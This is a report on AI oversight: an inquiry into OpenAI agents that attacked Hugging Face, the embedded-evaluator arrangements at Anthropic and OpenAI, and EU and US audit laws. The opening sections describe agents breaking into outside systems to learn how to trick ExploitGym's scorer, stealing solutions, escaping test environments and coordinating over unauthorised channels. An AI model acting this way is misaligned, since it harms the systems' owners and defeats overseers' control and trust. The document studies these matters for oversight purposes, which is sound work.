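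To study the agents' motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several labels. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about ExploitGym's automatic scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, but they concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's July account, the agents were trying to steal solutions. Most of the 100 agents were labelled as seeking both solutions and information about the scorer or access to it, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

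Even correct labels would describe only what the agents wrote, which may not match the process behind their actions. The same is true of the explanations that Casper and colleagues distrust. An experimenter would test a supposed motive by changing one condition and running the agents again. For example, if agents attacked Hugging Face because they feared that the scorer would read their transcripts, they should be less likely to attack after being told that it won't. The investigators could not run this test without the main model.

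They had the same difficulty with OpenAI's question about ExploitGym. They cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be hacked in the way the test requires, and they describe agents turning to cheating after deciding their task was impossible. The explanation is convincing, but nobody can measure how much the impossible tasks contributed without new runs.

The number of attackers does not provide a failure rate either, because the agents did not decide independently. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and about 700 attacked, but they joined because others had shared the means and asked for help. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Without a board, the total might have been close to zero. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such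 attacks happen.

### Comparison with OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside report 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two agree on the central facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was the main cause and that the models communicated through unauthorised channels. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be, because both reports rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

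The reports differ mostly in what they cover. OpenAI's covers about two months in less depth, while the investigators' concentrates on the week of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI admitted missing or failing to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board as early as late May. An outside inquiry should explain why nobody stopped it then, but that question was beyond this one's scope.

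OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators thought the usual filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They had not been asked to test this, so they did not verify OpenAI's claim.

They also could not examine how agents went further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, said the inquiry had covered only a small part of events, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the breach of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

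### OpenAI's influence on the text

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some figures and details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out. Readers cannot check that statement, but the investigators are publicly committed to it.

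Reuters reports that the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, but acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Softened wording is harder for readers to allow for than a redaction, because it leaves no visible gap.

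The investigators published facts that embarrassed OpenAI, including how little of the attack its first selection of transcripts covered, and they got better data by pointing out the gaps. So one online commenter went too far in arguing that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the commenter is right that OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators next time, and they knew this while writing.

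Protecting trade secrets does not require such control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, notes that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. An investigator could also give the unedited draft to a regulator who must keep it confidential. The company could still keep its secrets out of the published version, but the regulator could compare the two and say whether the changes had altered the findings.

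## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on records the company retrieved for it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company, often for months, with access to its internal systems and staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host such evaluators, on very different terms.

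### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves and how much its findings depend on the company's honesty.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline |
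| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | All relevant systems, working practices and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | The same as AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |

Suppose an auditor wants to check a company's count of users in crisis. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the company's description of its method and question the staff who wrote it. At AAL-2, they might also examine the software that labels the conversations and records of the software's mistakes. At AAL-4, they would have to verify that the company had not left awkward conversations out of its logs.

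Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to expire once those assumptions no longer hold. Slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, would get periodic thorough reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as API behavior.

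The proposal covers harm to ordinary users. One of its four categories of risk is "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. The other three are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and poor security for models and user data. But the executive summary's examples of what auditors should see include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, but no records of what users write or what the chatbot answers.

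More than 40 people contributed to the paper, including staff from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. All three organisations now work as embedded evaluators, so the scale partly reflects the auditors' own view of what they need.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

OpenAI says outsiders have tested its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. First, a model can do harm inside the company long before its public release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Second, the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of a model and how staff respond to its alerts. Third, a model may recognise that it is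 being tested.

Apollo is mainly concerned with models that escape human control, but the point about procedures applies equally to users in crisis. An evaluator inside the company could read the instructions for handling alerts about suicidal users and ask the staff whether they follow them.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, the effort to make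 models behave as their developers intend.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Similar to that of an employee who assesses risks | Similar to the second tier |

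SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

With METR, Anthropic can redact only customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture. It cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic removes something, METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself.

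METR had criticised Anthropic publicly before it received this access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of AI research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Its objections included the size of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on and the wording of the questions. Anthropic still gave METR its broadest access five months later. This single case is weak evidence against the suspicion that the company would admit only friendly reviewers.

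### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November offer less. Each evaluator has a defined subject and receives the material that OpenAI considers relevant to it. The table draws on the evaluators' own statements and on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

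| Assessor | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
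| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (tricking the scorer instead of doing the task) | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety documents |

OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, which would cover the software that monitors OpenAI's models. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

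Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

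### How Apollo might test its four claims

A six-person team from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Subversion here means a model trying to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
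2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive results from training runs, including the rewards and the model's available reasoning. To test the first claim, Apollo could look for cases where the model disabled a safety check and still received a high reward. It can also prompt versions of the model saved during training, which would help test the second claim.

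One clear example of subversion would disprove the third claim, but no sample can prove it. Suppose OpenAI's staff had used a model in a million sessions, and Apollo read 3,000 chosen at random without finding an attempt at subversion. By the rule of three, there could still be attempts in as many as 1 in 1,000 sessions, or 1,000 of the million. Apollo would have to rely on OpenAI's monitoring software to search the rest, and would need to know how much that software misses. Apollo could measure this by running the software on transcripts that contain subversive reasoning and counting how many it flags. The same experiment would test the fourth claim.

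Apollo's access has limits that could weaken all four tests. It covers only agreed models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can do little to check this without seeing the withheld material.

### What employees say

Staff can tell an evaluator about problems that nobody wrote down. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone outside this group contacts an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wanted to raise a concern confidentially would therefore have to go elsewhere.

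Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week in March, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and had not shared those records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

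The rule has a legitimate purpose. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and OpenAI can correct errors before they become public. But the rule also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its own account. Evaluators would lose less evidence if they could publish unconfirmed statements, clearly labeled, alongside OpenAI's reply.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use. Old messages show what staff knew at the time, which they may forget or choose not to mention in an interview. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

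OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety may also affect how freely their colleagues speak. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

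*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article from people who help AI whistleblowers, presents the dismissals as a warning about self-regulation. But the three employees' fears about the programme do not explain why OpenAI dismissed them. Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's defence of the programme but gives no reason for the dismissals, so its report does not establish that the company was punishing criticism. Remaining employees who suspect it was punishing criticism may still be more careful with evaluators.

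### The dispute over publication

In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had previously sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

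The disagreement is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, if a training method makes a model more persuasive, both competitors and people worried about manipulation would want to know the method. A company may have a sound commercial reason to remove it from a report, but readers then can't judge whether the danger is real.

Evaluators can reduce the damage by telling readers what effect the redactions had. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Evaluators had less freedom to explain the effect of redactions in a later pilot at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring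 its own agents between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently.

The evaluators found several weaknesses during the pilot, and OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the patches, so readers of the summary have to rely on OpenAI's statement.

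The new agreements with OpenAI are more open than that pilot. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control but gives OpenAI its report in advance, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". This last category is much wider than Anthropic's three, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

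Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. If OpenAI's tests missed manipulation by such a model, the public would not hear about it from Transluce. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can pressure the company. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

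*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a delay leaves users exposed without warning, and the report may describe a version that the company has already replaced.

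### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published in September lists five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. The table compares the reported terms of both arrangements with those conditions.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | No veto over findings; METR takes no payment | Transluce is unpaid and keeps editorial control; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
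| Several evaluators with different expertise | Only METR has the highest tier; others have narrower tasks | Four groups, all working on alignment and safeguards |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for limited reasons | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo and Transluce can explain how the limits affected them, but OpenAI's grounds for redaction are broader |
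| Protection against retaliation for unflattering findings | None reported | None reported |
| Access like that of senior employees doing similar work | Roughly met, except for protected information | Not met |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what the letter calls for, mainly because of the access it gives evaluators and its narrow grounds for redaction. It also has several features of AAL-2, including review of the company's practices as well as its models. Most of OpenAI's assessments look more like AAL-1, though with unusually deep access on a few subjects. OpenAI gives more groups a substantial role, which the letter also calls for because evaluators with different expertise may notice different problems and can publish their disagreements.

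As reported, neither arrangement meets the fourth condition. The letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when a company dislikes the findings. A company can also retaliate by not renewing an evaluator's invitation, and neither company has reported a commitment that would prevent this.

The letter names AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of terms that could become common. METR used it for its report on the four companies, and SecureBio has adopted it too. Transluce followed it for its mental health tests and will use it again to document the conditions at OpenAI. A shared format would make it easier to notice that one evaluator saw the raw reasoning of an internal model and another did not, but it would not give the second evaluator that access.

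Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its new assessments support its promise under the accord to accept "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well meet that promise, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. A company can submit its safety controls to an independent assessment without giving anyone an employee's access or measuring how often its products harm their users.

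### Funding and team size

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to please it. METR avoids this by taking no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to models and free tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workplace.

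This removes the most direct financial pressure, but the evaluators still depend on the companies for access. The companies also choose whom to invite, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but outsiders cannot check how OpenAI applies them.

Goodfire's position is the least clear. It analyses what happens inside models, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, who want to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company's engineers is different from auditing the company and reporting to the public on how it is doing.

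Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. They also call for new ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods, but its four assessors work under different terms.

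Unpaid evaluators must find money elsewhere, which probably keeps their teams small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and still leave some unread.

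A rough calculation supports Krell's concern when the aim is to find rare failures. If six people each read 50 conversations a day for four months, or about 85 working days, they would read 25,500 in total. If they found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 8,500. Showing that it was below 1 in 50,000 would take them about two years. They could use AI to read more, but would risk the same kinds of error as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

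Six people can do more with questions that don't require counting. They may need only a few documents and interviews to find out whether a company tested a safeguard before release, who overruled a warning, or whether a monitoring system covers every product.

### What the evaluators can see of users

The reported terms protect conversation logs even from the embedded evaluators with the broadest access. These evaluators work inside the companies that hold the logs, so they otherwise seem well placed to supply the information that other auditors lack.

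Two versions of the Reuters report differ on whether METR can read the conversations of Claude's users. The earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed customer data among the things that Anthropic could redact, which would let METR read the conversations as long as it did not publish them. The later version says that customer data "will remain off limits", which would prevent METR from reading them. This wording is stricter and more specific, so METR probably cannot read the conversations.

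It is less clear whether METR can see totals or summaries, such as those Clio produces, because the reported terms neither include nor exclude them.

In their announcements, the assessors at OpenAI mention transcripts from training runs, test runs and internal use, but no conversations with the public. Any user chats in the training data that OpenAI shares with Apollo would not be a random sample, because OpenAI would have chosen them for training. Transluce may learn less about users as an embedded evaluator than it did as an outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymised patterns from real chats for its mental health tests, but Transluce's list of materials for the pilot includes nothing similar.

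The Evaluator Forum's letter would not change this. The Forum asks for the access of a highly privileged employee, but allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. A company could therefore meet all five of the letter's conditions and still withhold every user's conversation from its evaluators. The exception protects people who confided in a chatbot and never agreed to let an auditor read what they wrote. But it weakens Anthropic's comparison with banks, because bank examiners can inspect individual customers' loan files when they need to.

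The assessments also address subjects far from everyday harm. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. At Anthropic, SecureBio studies biological and chemical weapons, and METR covers the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, with no reported emphasis on users' wellbeing. Faculty's planned work includes examining whether models behave as intended, which could include how they treat users, but Anthropic has given few details. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report that raised concern about how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models, another question about losing control of the technology.

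Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to a societal objective. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect models that manipulate people. If the tests miss a common form of manipulation, OpenAI may unknowingly be releasing products with that problem. But even good tests can detect manipulation only in the situations they cover, and users may encounter it in others.

This focus is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and an evaluator with six weeks cannot study everything. But it means that no embedded evaluator at either company is studying harm to ordinary users, although Brundage and colleagues include self-harm and addiction among the risks an audit should cover.

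Evaluators could study these harms without reading private conversations. With METR's level of access, they could test the software that counts users in crisis and ask employees what happens after it raises an alarm. A risk assessment team can already reach most of the systems and staff this would involve.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This approach would also suit a societal objective. For example, an AI company could claim that training did not reward its chatbot for encouraging delusions. To check this, an evaluator could examine whether the company used thumbs-up ratings as rewards, since users often approve of replies that confirm false beliefs. If the company claimed that the chatbot rarely encourages delusions even in demanding tests, simulated users would help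 check that. Planted conversations would help check a claim that the company's software detects such behavior. To check a claim that the behavior is rare in real conversations, the evaluator would need to read a sample of them, or have enough control over how the company counts cases to trust the result.

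## Laws on audits, logs and researcher access

Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators voluntarily and can stop. A law can force a company to open its records, but only the records the law covers. The table compares laws and bills in the European Union (EU) and the United States by what they make visible. Frontier developers are the companies that train the largest and most capable models.

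| Law or bill | Who has duties | What becomes visible | Who sees it | From | Ordinary chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Organisations that make or use AI for listed purposes, such as hiring | Automatic logs | Authorities, on request | December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models like those behind ChatGPT | The model, if the European Commission evaluates it | The Commission and its experts | August 2026 | Indirectly at most |
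| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, audits and internal data | Auditors, regulators and approved researchers | January 2027 for ChatGPT | Search, and perhaps chat |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race | An auditor, and the public in summary | July 2023 | No |
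| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety plans and serious incidents | The public sees the plans, and the state's emergency office the incidents | January 2026 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audits | Auditors | 2028 | No |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals per year | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention and the public | July 2027 | One count |
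| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Safety plans, audits and serious incidents | Auditors, the government and, with redactions, the public | Audits a year after enactment | No |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen candidates in the city must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

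The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest share to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. A ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

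The audit normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants, so it measures what happens in deployment. Someone auditing a chatbot would need conversation logs to do the same.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each employer judges whether its own tool does, and outsiders can't check. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working with the law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

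In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years.

Rejected job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone how it treated other applicants. Chatbot users can't see other people's conversations either, so a regulator that waits for their complaints will probably learn of few failures. Employers can exempt themselves less easily if a regulator names the companies a law covers, as the EU does under the Digital Services Act.

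### Logs and evaluations under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The organisations that make and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and the maker must show them to an authority that gives reasons for asking.

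These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because people confide in it, so the logging duty does not cover a conversation about suicide on the consumer app, although it does apply when a recruitment company uses the same model to rank applicants. Where the duty applies, the logs need not contain everything that people typed. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

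Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models directly, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

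The European Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act is much stronger than an invitation from the company, because the company can't choose the evaluator or veto the findings. But Article 92 gives access to the model, which contains no record of who uses it. The Commission can separately demand other information it needs to check compliance, and developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health. The Commission could therefore try to obtain counts of conversations with users in crisis, though the Act does not require companies to produce such counts routinely.

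The code of practice that most leading developers have signed makes this less likely. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code uses "harmful manipulation" to mean manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers, so the term would not cover a chatbot that makes one lonely user feel guilty about logging off.

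### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to everyday harm. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission designates as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. The Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which must comply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Designated services must assess and reduce risks including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

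According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules. The Commission could designate any other chatbot that qualified as a search engine or platform and reached 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules can also apply to a chatbot that is part of a larger service. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, already faced an investigation under the DSA. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

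*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists annual independent audits and access for vetted researchers among OpenAI's new duties. Under Article 37, OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion, and OpenAI publishes the report with confidential information removed.

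An audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) checks whether a company has met its duties under that law. An auditor might ask whether OpenAI's assessment of mental health risks considered delusions, what evidence the assessment used and whether the promised safeguards exist. To judge the evidence, the auditor could test the software that counts users in crisis. But the DSA sets no limit on failure rates, so a company can pass without anyone publishing its failure rate.

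Article 40 gives outside researchers two routes to data. One covers data that is publicly accessible on a service, such as posts on a social network, so it is of little use for private chats. The other lets vetted researchers request internal data to study the risks named in the DSA or the company's efforts to reduce them. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to send the company a binding request. The company can ask for changes within 15 days if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

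*We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (Masiello, 2025) noted in October 2025 that chatbot companies were not subject to the researcher access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A year later, researchers are already using those rules to study AI in search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. Under the DSA, a regulator would choose the participants and set the terms, which Anthropic did itself in its pilot with outside researchers.

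### Whether the designation reaches chat

OpenAI's duties under the DSA clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, but whether they cover the rest of ChatGPT is disputed. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that 159.1 million people in the EU use the search function, and note that they are only some of ChatGPT's users there. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversation. For example, an answer about who is standing in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a subsequent discussion about whom to vote for may not.

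It is unclear whether EU oversight of ChatGPT search extends to chat. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages, which suggests that one service can be partly covered. An OpenAI spokesperson also described the service narrowly in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026), saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service". But the Commission, quoted in the same article, claims the power to investigate the services' functions and "where applicable, any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is a related system, since OpenAI must assess risks from the systems connected to its search engine as well as from search itself.

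Olaizola Rosenblat points out that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. A single conversation may therefore include both replies that draw on search and replies from the model alone.

If researchers could see only the conversations that used search, their results could be badly biased. Suppose 1,000 users in crisis each have one conversation with the chatbot. In 200 of the conversations, it searches the web, perhaps for a local helpline, and 1% of these go wrong. In the other 800, the user just confides in it, and 4% go wrong. The overall failure rate is 3.4%, but researchers who saw only the search conversations would find a rate of 1%.

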